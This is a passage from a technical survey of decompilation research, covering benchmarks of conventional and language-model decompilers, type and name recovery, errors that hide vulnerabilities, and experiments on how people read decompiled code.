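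The manual doesn't cover what the device's manufacturer connected to the pin. Pin 10 might light an indicator or open a valve, depending on the circuit board. A programmer would normally record this in a name such as `VALVE_PIN`, but an overseer without the source needs the circuit diagram or the device itself to find out.

### The same functions on nine kinds of processor

The nRF52840 executes Thumb-2, a compact ARM instruction set that mixes two-byte and four-byte instructions and is common in small devices. *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli et al., 2026), a large comparison of AI tools that turn binaries back into source code, found Thumb-2 the hardest target. Kohli and colleagues took 500 C functions of varying difficulty from a public collection and compiled each one for nine architectures at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols, which gave 45,000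 samples. Four architectures are standard (64-bit and 32-bit x86, 64-bit ARM and 64-bit RISC-V). The other five, four ARM variants and MIPS, are common in embedded devices.

Kohli and colleagues then ran eight recovery methods based on language models. Three take assembly as input, and five take pseudocode, which in this study came from Ghidra. Earlier studies had used 53 different metrics, so they chose seven that cover different kinds of failure. The table gives the average scores of Agent4Decompile, which repairs its code over several rounds using compiler errors and test results, and FidelityGPT, which looks for distortions in the pseudocode and corrects them in a single pass.

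| Metric | What it measures | Agent4Decompile | FidelityGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompilation with interface | Share of functions that compile and that other code can call as it called the original | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Re-execution | Share that also produce the right outputs in tests | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Byte-wise match | Share that compile to the original machine code, apart from addresses the linker fills in | 0.22 | 0.17 |
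| Data-flow match | How far values pass from one operation to the next as in the source | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Syntax match | Similarity of grammatical structure to the source | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Edit similarity | Similarity of the text, character by character | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Readability gain | Improvement on Ghidra's pseudocode, using a score built from 31 features of the text | 0.05 | 0.42 |

Agent4Decompile ranked first on behaviour but barely improved the pseudocode's readability. Kohli and colleagues attribute this to the defensive code that such tools add to make their output compile.

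Agent4Decompile's re-execution rate was 0.40 to 0.41 on the two Thumb-2 architectures, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 on the other seven. One of those seven, ARMv7-A, is also a 32-bit ARM architecture and scored 0.61, so ARM code in general doesn't explain the lower rates. The study does not establish the cause.

Methods that read assembly depended even more on the processor. The assembly version of LLM4Decompile, trained on x86-64, had a re-execution rate of 0.22 on x86-64 and 0.00 on 32-bit x86. Methods that started from pseudocode generally held up better on unfamiliar processors, and Kohli and colleagues suggest this is because Ghidra's output looks much the same across processors. People probably benefit too, since an auditor who reads C does not have to learn nine instruction sets.

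Optimisation had a smaller effect than Thumb-2. Agent4Decompile's rate fell from 0.64 with no optimisation to 0.59, 0.56 and 0.54 at three increasing levels of optimisation, and was 0.58 when the compiler optimised for size. Stripping the symbols lowered the rate only from 0.59 to 0.58, but this doesn't show how much harder the code became to read, because the tests check only behaviour, which doesn't depend on names. For the version of LLM4Decompile that takes pseudocode as input, stripping cut the readability gain from 0.19 to 0.01.

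A smaller experiment covered other languages. Kohli and colleagues had an AI model translate 50 of the C functions into five more languages, checked the translations with tests, compiled everything for x86-64 and stripped it. A general-purpose language model then worked from Ghidra's pseudocode, with one chance to correct compiler errors. It tried to recover each function both in its original language and as C. These are the shares that passed the tests:

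| Original language | Recovered in that language | Recovered as C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | 59% |
| Go | 16% | 7% |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

The low figures have different causes. In C++ and Rust, 80% to 88% of the recovered functions compiled, but the test program could not call them because the model had got their arguments or return types wrong. Some of these functions may still have had the right logic. Most of the Fortran functions ran, but 82% of the attempts gave wrong outputs, which is a more serious failure for anyone relying on the result. Go and Rust compilers also add a lot of code, such as checks that an array index is in range, and the model struggled to separate this from what the programmer wrote. Decompilers print C-like text whatever the original language, which may be why C was usually easier to recover.

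None of the seven metrics involves a human reader. If a tool renamed the bank's `balance` field `funds`, its edit similarity would fall, though a reader would understand the code just as well. Code with a misleading name could still pass every test. The metrics also score functions individually, whereas an auditor has to work out how thousands of them fit together. A re-execution rate of 0.58 shows how often a tool reproduced a function's tested behaviour, not how much of a program a person could understand.

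### Formats that keep more

Java compilers normally produce bytecode, which is instructions for a virtual machine rather than a real processor. The virtual machine is a program that carries out those instructions on whatever computer it is running on. Microsoft's .NET languages work in a similar way. The virtual machine links the parts of a program by name and checks their types, so the files have to contain the names of classes, methods and fields, and the types of each method's arguments. The files also mark which bytes are instructions. A bytecode decompiler can therefore read directly from the files much of the information that a machine code decompiler has to guess.

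Java and .NET bytecode does not include comments, and it includes the names of local variables only if the developer leaves debug information in. Developers can also scramble the remaining names, or compile the programs to ordinary machine code, which removes most of the advantage bytecode gives a reader.

In *Demystifying and Assessing Code Understandability in Java Decompilation*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how readable decompiled Java code is. They compiled 2,041 files from 14 Java projects and decompiled them with three tools that did not use language models. The best of the three, CFR, produced code that compiled again and passed the projects' tests for 1,730 files, or 85%. This rate is not directly comparable with the 58% from Kohli and colleagues, who ran a different test on different code, but whole files are harder to decompile correctly than single functions.

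Qin and colleagues then took 429 of the more substantial files that all three tools had handled correctly, which gave them 1,287 decompiled versions. Two graduate students compared each version with its source, using the coding guidelines of Oracle, Google and Alibaba, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 72.6% of the versions about as understandable as the source, 21.0% clearly less so and 6.4% more so.

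These figures describe favourable conditions. The researchers had already removed failed decompilations. They also excluded variable names from the judgement, because most but not all of the projects had kept them as debug information. The students rated the code against style rules rather than trying to find a bug in it or explain what it did. The study measures how well decompilers restore the arrangement of code, which is only part of what a reader needs.

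Java compilers, like C compilers, replace named constants with plain numbers. Where one programmer had multiplied by a constant called `gridSize`, the decompiler Fernflower printed `1.6777216E7`. More often, the files that were harder to read had deeply nested conditions or lacked helpful parentheses.

Qin and colleagues also checked whether automatic measures matched the students' judgments. Cognitive Complexity, a rule-based measure that counts branches and nesting, identified 79 of the 270 files that the students had found harder than the source. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, identified 68. Kohli and colleagues used a different readability score, but it is also calculated from the text alone and could miss the same kinds of difficulty.

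Engel and colleagues propose a version of the ELF format that keeps information the compiler had about the program's layout, including which bytes are instructions, which numbers are addresses, and where one variable ends and the next begins. They built 198 test programs in this format, stripped and disassembled them, then rebuilt them from the disassembly. All but one still passed every test. The extra information made the files 27% larger, compared with 158% for full debug information.

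The format leaves out names so that companies can publish such files without revealing much more of their source than they do now. It would spare an auditor most of the guesswork about what is code and what is data, but a marker such as `is_staff` would still appear as "offset 4". The auditor would also have to trust or check the added records, because a dishonest supplier could label code as data.

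## Measurements of decompiler output: what is recovered and what is wrong

To test a decompiler, researchers compile programs whose source they have, decompile the binaries and compare the output with the original. Some compare types or names and others compare behaviour, and a tool that does well on one of these may do badly on another.

### Defects beyond missing names

In *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024) catalogued the defects in decompiled C code. They ran Hex-Rays on programs from GitHub, which gave them nearly 8.9 million functions, and picked 200 of the shorter ones at random. They listed the defects they found in the first 100, then used that list to label the other 100 and 10 longer functions. To check that the list wasn't specific to Hex-Rays, they decompiled 25 of the functions again with Ghidra, angr and RetDec, another open-source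 tool. Two other researchers also labelled samples. Dramko and colleagues tightened the definitions after the first round, and in the second round the labellers agreed well about which lines had defects.

The list has 52 entries in 15 classes. It covers code that behaves differently from the source, and code that behaves the same but takes a form that C programmers rarely use. It leaves out harmless differences of style, such as where a curly bracket goes. Wrong names and types are on the list, but the researchers did not mark them in the samples because they vastly outnumber everything else. These are some of the other classes:

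| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Awkward access to memory | `current->next` becomes `*((_QWORD *)(v5 + 8))` |
| Extra variables | A new variable holds a result that the source passed straight to another function |
| Odd form of a constant | The text `"}\n"`, a closing bracket and a line break, becomes the number 2685 |
| Obscure control flow | The inner workings of a library function appear where the source only called it |
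| Broken-up records | The fields of one record appear as unrelated variables |
| Wrong return behaviour | A function that returns nothing in the source now returns a value |
| Different meaning | A function call has an argument that the source did not pass |

2685 comes from the codes of the two characters, 125 and 10. An x86-64 processor stores a number's lowest byte first, so a compiler can write both characters in one step as 10 × 256 + 125. A reader who sees 2685 in pseudocode has little reason to think of punctuation, and better variable names would not help.

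Decompilers differ in how many mistakes they make and what kind. In the 25 functions that all four tools decompiled, the researchers found 2 expressions in Ghidra's output that differed in meaning from the source, 9 in Hex-Rays' output, 28 in RetDec's and 52 in angr's. Hex-Rays added a return value 11 times to functions that had none. Ghidra never did this, but it once dropped a return value that the source had. The sample is small and comes from ordinary open-source projects. Malware authors often scramble their code on purpose, and decompilers may fail on such code in other ways.

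According to Dramko and colleagues, fixed rules could repair six of the 15 classes if the decompiler had the right types. For example, a decompiler that had the layout of the record at `v5` and the original names could print `current->next` again.

### How often decompilers get types right

Soni, Dutcher and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Binary Type Inference Techniques in Decompilers*, compiled C programs with debug information to get the correct variables and types, then stripped the binaries and ran five tools on them. One of the five, Retypd, is a type-inference method that works inside Ghidra. The table shows the share of the original variables that each tool found and typed correctly, for the 94 unoptimised and 106 optimised binaries that every tool could process.

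| Tool | No optimisation (`-O0`) | Ordinary optimisation (`-O2`) |
|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 36% | 50% |
| angr | 29% | 29% |
| Ghidra | 22% | 30% |
| Retypd | 20% | 17% |
| Binary Ninja | 19% | 27% |

Hex-Rays' better result on optimised code is misleading. The study counts only variables on the stack, the area of memory where functions keep local data. Optimised programs keep most of their local variables in registers, so the number to find fell from 28,564 to 3,492. Hex-Rays also listed stack variables that the source did not have, and these made up 21% of the variables it listed in unoptimised code and 61% in optimised code.

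Once the tools had found a variable, they usually got its size right, but they were much worse at identifying its type. In optimised code, Hex-Rays correctly identified what 41% of pointers pointed to, and both the element type and the length of 15% of arrays. It recognised 17% of records, but Soni and colleagues counted only records that a tool could name outright, such as the standard type `FILE`. They did not assess how well tools reconstruct records that the programmer defined, such as the bank's `struct holder`.

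An auditor reading the bank's withdrawal check can therefore be fairly confident that the value at offset 4 is four bytes wide. The auditor will usually have to work out whether that value belongs to a customer, an account or a session.

### Guessing names back

Compilation removes most names, so a tool can only propose likely ones. The earliest tools used hand-written rules. DREAM, for instance, could name a variable after its role in a call to a known library function, as Abusabha and Hwang describe. If a program passes two variables to `strcpy`, which copies text, one must be the source and the other the destination.

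In 2018 Jaffe, Lacomis and colleagues, in *Meaningful Variable Names for Decompiled Code*, treated the problem as translation. Software for translating French learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. They made the equivalent for code by compiling and decompiling C projects from GitHub and matching each variable in the pseudocode with the source variable that the program used in the most similar way. Given a decompiled line *f*, their system looks for the line *e* with natural names that makes this product largest:

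P(*f* | *e*) × P(*e*)

The first factor is the probability that compiling and decompiling *e* would produce *f*. The second is the probability that a C programmer would write *e*, which the system estimates from ordinary source code. By Bayes' rule, the line with the largest product of the two is the most probable original.

In one example, a function that reports errors had four arguments called `ctxt`, `error`, `msg` and `val`, which the decompiler printed as `a1` to `a4`. The system restored the last three names exactly and proposed `ctx` for the first. It also suggested `status` for a fifth variable that the decompiler had added. Most results were much worse. Over the whole test, the system recovered 12.7% of names exactly and approximated 16.2%.

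Neural networks soon did better. Lacomis and others built DIRE (2019) as an add-on for Hex-Rays. One part of its network processes the pseudocode as a sequence of symbols, another processes the tree of nested statements and expressions, and a third combines the two to predict each variable's name from all its uses in the function. Its successor, DIRTY, predicts names and types together because each helps predict the other. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) reports that DIRTY recovered 66.4% of the original names and 75.8% of the original types. VarBERT, also from 2021, reached up to 84.15% for names, according to *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026).

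These percentages come from different test sets, so the rise from 12.7% to 84% overstates the progress. Won, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *REBENCH* that AsmDepictor, a tool that proposes function names, scored 0.715 out of 1 on its developers' own data but 0.05 in a comparison by the developers of a rival tool. One reason for such gaps is that programmers copy code between GitHub projects. If the same function is in both the training data and the test set, a model can score well by memorizing it.

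Won and colleagues therefore removed duplicates and very short functions, and worked from properly stripped binaries. They tested seven open language models on function names, variable names and types. On unoptimised x86-64 code, five of the seven had F1 scores above 0.1 for variable names. On optimised code, all seven scored about 0.05. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most of a model's proposals are right and it misses few of the correct names. The models are small by current standards, with 13 to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Won and colleagues did not test the large commercial ones. The strongest current models may do much better, but the result shows that high scores on older tests do not carry over to harder ones.

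### Why matching the original name is a weak test

Many studies count a name as correct only if it is identical to the original. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) gives an example in which the source variables are `count`, `buffer` and `total`, and the decompiled variables are `count`, `buf` and `total`. Two of the three names match, so the score is 0.667, although `buf` would not confuse any programmer.

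Won and colleagues cite an experiment by Feitelson and others in which two developers had only a 6.9% chance of choosing the same name for the same thing. A model could therefore name everything as sensibly as a second programmer would and still score very low on this test.

REBench gives partial credit instead. It splits names into words and looks up whether the words have related meanings. If the original is `extract_trim_name` and the model proposes `get_file_name`, then `name` matches and `get` counts as a synonym of `extract`. Of the original words, only `trim` has no counterpart, so the proposal scores 0.8. This seems generous, because a reader would expect a function called `get_file_name` to deal with files, and nothing in the original name suggests that it does. If the scoring also penalised the extra word `file`, the proposal would score 0.67.

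Both methods also give every variable equal weight. A tool can do well on loop counters and buffers, whose names are easy to guess and matter little, and still fail on the one field that decides who may withdraw money. Both methods also treat the programmer's own name as the right answer. If the thief in the bank example had kept the name `is_staff` for his private override, a tool that restored it would be scored as fully correct, even though the name is misleading. Only experiments with readers can show how much recovered names help people in practice.

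### Clean code that gives wrong answers

Readable pseudocode can misstate what a program does. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks five integers in turn and returns the position of the first one that is not above zero. angr's version is a tidy chain of `if` and `else`, but it declares the numbers as unsigned, so they can never be negative. The value −3 becomes 4,294,967,293 and passes a check it should fail. Ghidra's version is harder to read, with expressions such as `(0 < e) + 4`, but it always gives the right answer.

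Their benchmark therefore scores three things separately. For readability, three language models compare the decompiled code with the source and score it from 1 to 10 on 18 points. For recompilability, a language model gets up to 50 rounds to repair the code so that it builds. For functionality, the researchers run the original and the rebuilt program on the same inputs and compare the printed output. They wrote 240 small test functions in eight source files and compiled each file in 80 ways, varying the compiler, the optimisation level, the processor and the debug information. They ran five decompilers on the resulting 640 binaries.

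| Decompiler | Readability: structure | Readability: purpose | Built after repair | Rebuilt programs with some output right | Rebuilt programs with all output right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 7.3 | 3.5 | 65% | 30% | 3.4% |
| Ghidra | 6.9 | 4.0 | 66% | 23% | 1.1% |
| BinaryAI | 6.9 | 2.5 | 47% | 15% | 0.3% |
| RetDec | 5.8 | 2.5 | 50% | 1% | 0.0% |
| angr | 5.8 | 2.5 | 38% | 9% | 1.0% |

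The "purpose" column shows how well the output conveys what the code is meant to do, for instance by recognising a standard algorithm or adding a useful comment. Every tool got its lowest readability mark for purpose. The last two columns cover the programs that GLM-4.7, one of the three repairing models, rebuilt. "Some output right" includes the programs that got everything right.

The figures for exact output understate the decompilers' accuracy. Each binary contains all the test functions from one source file, as many as 48, and a single wrong line prevents a match. Where the researchers could compare individual functions, inputs and outputs agreed 78.5% of the time. The model that repaired the code may also have introduced some of the errors, because its task was to make the code compile, with no check on behaviour.

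Decompiled code was most readable when the original compiler had not optimised the program, yet only 8.6% of those programs printed any correct output after being rebuilt. Although code decompiled from programs built at `-O3` was the least readable, considerably more of those programs printed some correct output. The choice of compiler hardly affected readability, but 26.5% of programs built with Clang printed at least some correct output, compared with 10.2% of those built with GCC. An auditor therefore can't judge the accuracy of decompiled code by its readability.

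### Running the original and the rewrite on the same inputs

Language models that tidy up pseudocode make this problem more serious, because they are best at producing neat code. Their developers usually check that the output compiles and passes a few supplied tests. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* argues against such pass-or-fail tests because they cannot detect changes on paths that no test takes.

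In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) instead generated new inputs for each function. They wrote a small program, called a driver, to feed data to the original function. A fuzzer then ran the original repeatedly, varying the data to reach new parts of the code, and collected useful inputs. The researchers then replaced the original with the decompiled function and ran it on the same inputs. They compared the return values, the data each version wrote and the global variables, and recorded any crash or hang. A function counted as matched only if it agreed with the original on every input.

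One test used 291 functions from libraries on GitHub. The inputs reached 90% of the lines in an average function, so the test could miss some differences, and the matched rates below are upper limits.

| System | Starts from | Builds | Matches the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Binary | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's pseudocode | 90% | 62% |
| DeGPT-Qwen | Ghidra's pseudocode | 74% | 69% |
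| Hex-Rays | Binary | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays' pseudocode | 80% | 71% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays' pseudocode | 41% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | Assembly | 41% | 28% |

Almost everything that compiled from Ghidra's output also behaved correctly. LLM4Decompile, the model that raised the build rate most, got another 15% of the functions to compile, but the share that behaved like the original fell by 12 percentage points. The model got 42 functions right that Ghidra had not, but failed on 77 that Ghidra had got right. Someone who looked only at build rates would choose the model over Ghidra and get more code that behaves differently from the binary.

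The supplied tests miss many of these errors. Liu, Raff and Micinski examined 12,133 decompiled functions from existing decompiler benchmarks, all of which had passed every supplied test. On new inputs, 4.9% behaved differently from the original, and most of those gave a wrong result without crashing.

### A worked example: decode6

One of those functions, `decode6`, converts a position number into a column and a row on a grid. It numbers the cells in vertical bands six columns wide, except for the last band, which has whatever width remains. The ten supplied tests use position numbers from 0 to 124, none of which is in the last band. SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile each produced a version that passed all ten tests.

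SK2Decompile's version uses one variable for both the normal band width, 6, and the width of the current band. The two widths are equal until the last band. An example is position 100 on a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high. Division drops any remainder, and "mod" means the remainder.

| Step | Original | SK2Decompile's version |
|---|---|---|
| Which band: 100 / (6 × 8) | 2 | 2 |
| Which band is last: (16 − 4) / 6 | 2 | 2 |
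| Width of the last band: 16 − 2 × 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Cells in the earlier bands | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Position within the band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| Column | 2 × 6 + (4 mod 4) = 12 | 2 × 4 + (36 mod 4) = 8 |
| Row | 7 − 4 / 4 = 6 | 7 − 36 / 4 = −2 |

The original function gives column 12, row 6, but the rewritten one gives column 8, row −2, which isn't on the grid. A program that used this result to look up a cell would read or write the wrong part of memory. SK2Decompile's version matched the original on 70 of 100 generated inputs.

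LLM4Decompile made a subtler change. To decide whether a position is in the last band, the original divides and compares two band numbers. The rewritten function multiplies instead, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. But for a grid 10¹⁰ columns wide and 10⁹ rows high, the product is about 10¹⁹, and a signed 64-bit number can hold only about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. The product wraps round to a negative number, so the function puts position 0 in the last band and returns a row of about −2 × 10¹⁸. Few real grids are that large, so the error might never matter in normal use, but attackers look for such inputs. The rewritten function agreed with the original on 66 of the 100 inputs.

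The pseudocode from Ghidra and Hex-Rays agreed with the original on all 100 inputs.

### Vulnerabilities that disappeared

Auditors often read decompiled code to find security flaws, so Liu, Raff and Micinski also tested 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities. For each function, they had at least one input that crashed the original, and a faithful decompilation should crash on the same input.

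LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of the functions, and in 25 of those the crash no longer happened. That is nearly 9% of all the functions tested and almost 14% of those that compiled. When GLM-5.2 worked directly from assembly, 66 functions compiled and 11 of those no longer crashed. The flaw could disappear if it depended on the exact size of a number, a particular constant or a missing check, and the model changed that detail. An analyst who tested the rewritten code would conclude that the program was safe, while the binary on users' machines still had the flaw.

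Ghidra's own output kept all of the flaws, and that of Hex-Rays lost three. But Ghidra's output compiled for only 30% of the vulnerable functions and Hex-Rays' for only 23%, mainly because the functions used project-specific types. For most of these functions, an analyst had to choose between rewritten code that they could run but not fully trust and pseudocode that they could only read.

### Visible gaps and invented details

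Conventional decompilers usually mark what they can't recover. Ghidra writes `undefined4` for four bytes of unknown type and `DAT_` followed by an address for data it can't identify. Hex-Rays writes expressions such as `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, which means "the four bytes at offset 40 from where `a1` points". These placeholders are ugly and often stop the code from compiling, but they let a reader see what the decompiler failed to recover.

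To turn that expression into natural C, a language model has to replace offset 40 with a named field in a record of some type, and the binary contains neither the name nor the type. Liu, Raff and Micinski found that most of the models removed between 40% and 98% of the placeholders. They then searched the results for invented fields, types and function calls, meaning ones that were in neither the pseudocode nor the original source. Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with an invention behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. For the vulnerable functions, the figures were 59% and 31%.

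These figures don't prove that invented names and errors cause one another, because difficult functions may lead to more of both, although the gap remained among functions of similar length. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 12% of the invented names referred to nothing in the original, and the rest referred to something real under another name. Often the model had replaced a project's own helper with a standard library function, which may do almost the same thing.

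This difference affects where an auditor knows to look for errors. An auditor who sees `undefined4` next to a security check knows that the type needs investigation. If a language model has written `session->timeout` there instead, the auditor can't tell from the text which part came from the binary and which part the model supplied. Dramko and colleagues quote a professional reverse engineer from an earlier interview study who trusted Hex-Rays because it was "only wrong in specific ways". People can learn to watch for those mistakes. A language model's mistakes are less predictable, and they look like the work of a competent programmer.

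Conventional tools also make mistakes without marking them. The incorrect unsigned numbers in angr's output looked normal, and Hex-Rays adds return values that were not in the source code. Pseudocode from any tool can therefore be wrong even when it contains no placeholders.

Using language models more cautiously reduces the damage. DeGPT-Qwen edits Ghidra's pseudocode in place instead of writing a new version. It removed only 16% of the placeholders and invented almost nothing. Its output matched the original for 69% of the GitHub functions, close to Ghidra's 74%, and none of the known vulnerabilities disappeared.

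### Does checking fix the errors?

These models can revise a first draft by compiling it, running it and using what went wrong to try again. In *AutoDecompiler*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this in up to three rounds. In one of their examples, the original function fills an array with numbers that rise by two, so for an input of 3 it should return 3, 5, 7. The model's first attempt compiled and looked reasonable but returned 3, 7, 9, because it used `(i + 1) * 2` instead of `i * 2`. The model corrected the formula after receiving both the wrong output and the right one.

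The table shows the share of functions that passed all their tests, with and without various kinds of feedback or training. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming exercises, translated into C.

| Change | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 alone, then with DecLLM, a repair loop that uses compiler errors and test runs | 72% → 84% | 61% → 67% |
| GPT-5.6 alone, then inside the coding agent Codex | 60% → 66% | 56% → 52% |
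| AutoDecompiler with three rounds of feedback, before and after training to use it | 73% → 94% | 62% → 65% |

Feedback usually helps, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the test. The gain is large on HumanEval but only a few points on MBPP, where the coding agent made results worse. The trained model was trained on pseudocode from Hex-Rays, and its HumanEval score fell from 94% to 51% when it received Ghidra's instead.

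Liu, Raff and Micinski got far worse results from AutoDecompiler. They tested the version that reads assembly directly, and 2% of the GitHub functions matched the original. On HumanEval, 1% passed the supplied tests, whereas AutoDecompiler's developers report 73% to 88%, depending on the model's size. The gap suggests that the two groups ran the model under different conditions, and a user could not count on the higher figures.

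A model that receives feedback from a set of tests may also learn only to pass those tests. Both wrong versions of `decode6` would have passed the ten supplied tests, however many rounds the models had. Feedback is more convincing when it comes from inputs chosen to explore the original program's behavior. CHISEL, a tool by Kohli and others, takes this approach, using a fuzzer to guide a model's repairs, according to Liu, Raff and Micinski. An auditor without the source can in principle do the same, because running the binary gives the correct outputs. In practice, someone has to isolate each function and work out what kind of data it expects, which is hardest for functions that use a project's own types.

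Repairs can also make code harder to read. DecLLM's loop raised DeepSeek-V4's test results but lowered the code's score on an automatic measure of readability, from 52 to 42 out of 100 on HumanEval and from 56 to 42 on MBPP. AutoDecompiler scored about 70 on the same measure, so this loss of readability is not inevitable.

Tests cannot detect a misleading name, so an auditor who uses such a tool needs to compare the rewritten version with the raw pseudocode to see which names the model supplied.

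## Experiments with people reading source and decompiled code

To learn how much the defects in decompiled code matter to an overseer, researchers have to test how well people understand the code they read. None of the experiments described here makes the obvious comparison, in which one group reads a program's source, another reads the decompiled version, and both do the same tasks. Some remove the names from ordinary source code, which is only one of the changes a compiler makes. The rest compare different kinds of decompiled code, or compare people reading decompiled code with and without help from a language model.

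### Taking the names out of source code

Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), asked nine professional developers at an Israeli technology company to work out what six Java methods (functions) do. The methods came from popular libraries, had 15 to 30 lines each and handled arrays or text. The researchers hid all the method names. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names and the others saw `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. Those who started with letters received the real names later, in two stages. The times below run until a developer gave a correct explanation, so the last column probably understates how long people would need without the names.

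| Method | What it does | Original names | Letters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | Reverses part of an array | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny` | Finds the earliest match for any of several search texts | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween` | Extracts the text between pairs of tags | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| `repeat` | Repeats a text a given number of times | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
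| `replaceChars` | Swaps individual characters for others | 4.5–10 minutes, but half the answers were wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Shortens a text by replacing its middle | One wrong answer, and one developer gave up after 21 minutes | About the same time, all correct |

The difference in time was statistically significant for the first three methods. Names also helped developers notice details. The range that `reverse` works on excludes its end position, which is why the code contains a `- 1`. Everyone who started with letters instead of names missed this until the name `endIndexExclusive` appeared, and one developer said he had noticed the `- 1` but misjudged it. Mistakes about where a range ends are a common cause of security flaws, so an auditor would want to notice such details.

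The other three methods had poor names. `replaceChars` takes two texts, called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Given "ab" and "xy", it changes every *a* to *x* and every *b* to *y*. Two of the four developers who saw the original names concluded that it performs an ordinary search and replace, which would change "ab" to "xy" only where the two letters appear together. In `abbreviateMiddle`, an integer used to calculate lengths is named `targetString` (misspelled in the original), which suggests text. Avidan and Feitelson noticed the bad names only during the experiment. Half of this small selection from popular libraries had confusing names, so such names are probably common elsewhere too.

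The study had only nine developers, all men from one division of one company, so each comparison rests on a few people. Its finding that good names help agrees with a larger study by Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, in which over 100 programmers described functions. That study found signs that full words and abbreviations work better as names than single letters.

A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Eye-Tracking Insights into the Effects of Type Annotations and Identifier Naming*, Alznauer, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 computing students as they read 20 short Python functions. For each function, the students had to choose the correct output for a given input from four options. Some students always saw meaningful variable names, and others always saw runs of the alphabet such as `abcde` and `fgh`. Each student read some functions with type annotations,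 such as `key: int`, which state what kind of data a variable holds, and some without. The researchers dropped five students who failed more than half the tasks.

With annotations, the students took an average of 64 seconds when the names were meaningful and 71 seconds when they were not. Without annotations, the averages were 61 and 62 seconds. The overall effect of names on time was statistically significant, but accuracy hardly differed, at 87% with meaningful names and 86% without. Annotations did not improve accuracy either, and students took about six seconds longer with them, but 85% of the students said the annotations had helped.

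The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Readers predicting an output have to step through the operations, which are the same whatever the variables are called, whereas names often indicate what a method is for. Alznauer and colleagues cite a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Schankin and others, in which descriptive names helped programmers find logic errors 14% faster but did not help them find syntax errors. The Python experiment also used easy functions and annotated only simple types such as numbers and lists, so it can't show how much readers lose when a compiler removes a record type like the bank's `struct holder`.

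### Decompiled Java with and without names

Compiled Java files normally keep names, so researchers can test how names affect people who read decompiled code. In *A family of experiments...* (2013), Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues tested code-scrambling techniques by having 74 students at four universities act as attackers. The students worked on two small programs, a car-racing game and a chat program, each with 1,000 to 1,200 lines.

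The students received decompiled code in one of three versions. The first kept the original names of classes, fields and methods, and the second replaced them with random names. The third kept the original names, but the researchers had added fake branches containing random, faulty code. Each branch depended on a condition that was never true, though a reader could not easily tell. These additions roughly tripled the length of the programs, to more than 3,600 lines.

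Some tasks tested understanding, such as finding the code that counts a car's laps. Others were attacks, such as changing the game so that the car never runs out of fuel, and the researchers tested the altered programs to see whether the attacks had worked. Two of the five experiments compared original names with random ones, one compared the original code with the version containing fake branches, and two compared random names with fake branches. Ceccato and colleagues concluded that random names hindered the attacks more than fake branches did.

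Losing the names did more harm than adding over 2,000 lines of misleading code. The result may not hold for other tasks or for experienced attackers, and the students could run the programs as well as read them. Still, of the experiments here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of names in decompiled code.

### Decompilers designed for human readers

A decompiler can also help readers by arranging code more clearly. In *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware*, Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues (2016) extended DREAM, the research decompiler that removes `goto` statements. Their version, DREAM++, also simplifies expressions, restores familiar forms of loop and recognises library functions that the compiler has copied into other code. It uses fixed rules to name a loop counter `i` and to name other variables after their roles in library calls, such as one that downloads a file.

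One of their examples comes from Simda, a malware family that generates internet addresses for contacting its operators. It builds each address by taking letters alternately from a list of consonants and a list of vowels. DREAM++ prints the test that chooses between the lists as `i % 2 == 0`, which means "`i` is even". Hex-Rays spreads the same test over several lines that mix memory addresses with the number `0x80000001`.

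Yakdan (2018), in *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation*, describes the design of the experiment in detail. To avoid favouring their own tool, the researchers asked three independent malware analysts for functions from real malware they had worked on. The six tasks included code from Simda and from the Stuxnet worm. Each participant did two tasks with each of three decompilers without knowing which was which, and the order varied between participants. The participants were 21 students who had taken a course in malware analysis and 9 professional analysts. These were their average scores:

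| Decompiler | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM++ | 70% | 85% |
| DREAM | 51% | 79% |
| Hex-Rays | 38% | 61% |

Students who used DREAM++ scored higher than professionals who used Hex-Rays. Professionals got most of their improvement from DREAM, which restructures the code but lacks DREAM++'s new names and simplifications. Students improved more between DREAM and DREAM++. Perhaps experienced analysts need less help with names and expressions, but nine people are too few to establish that, and DREAM++ changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of names.

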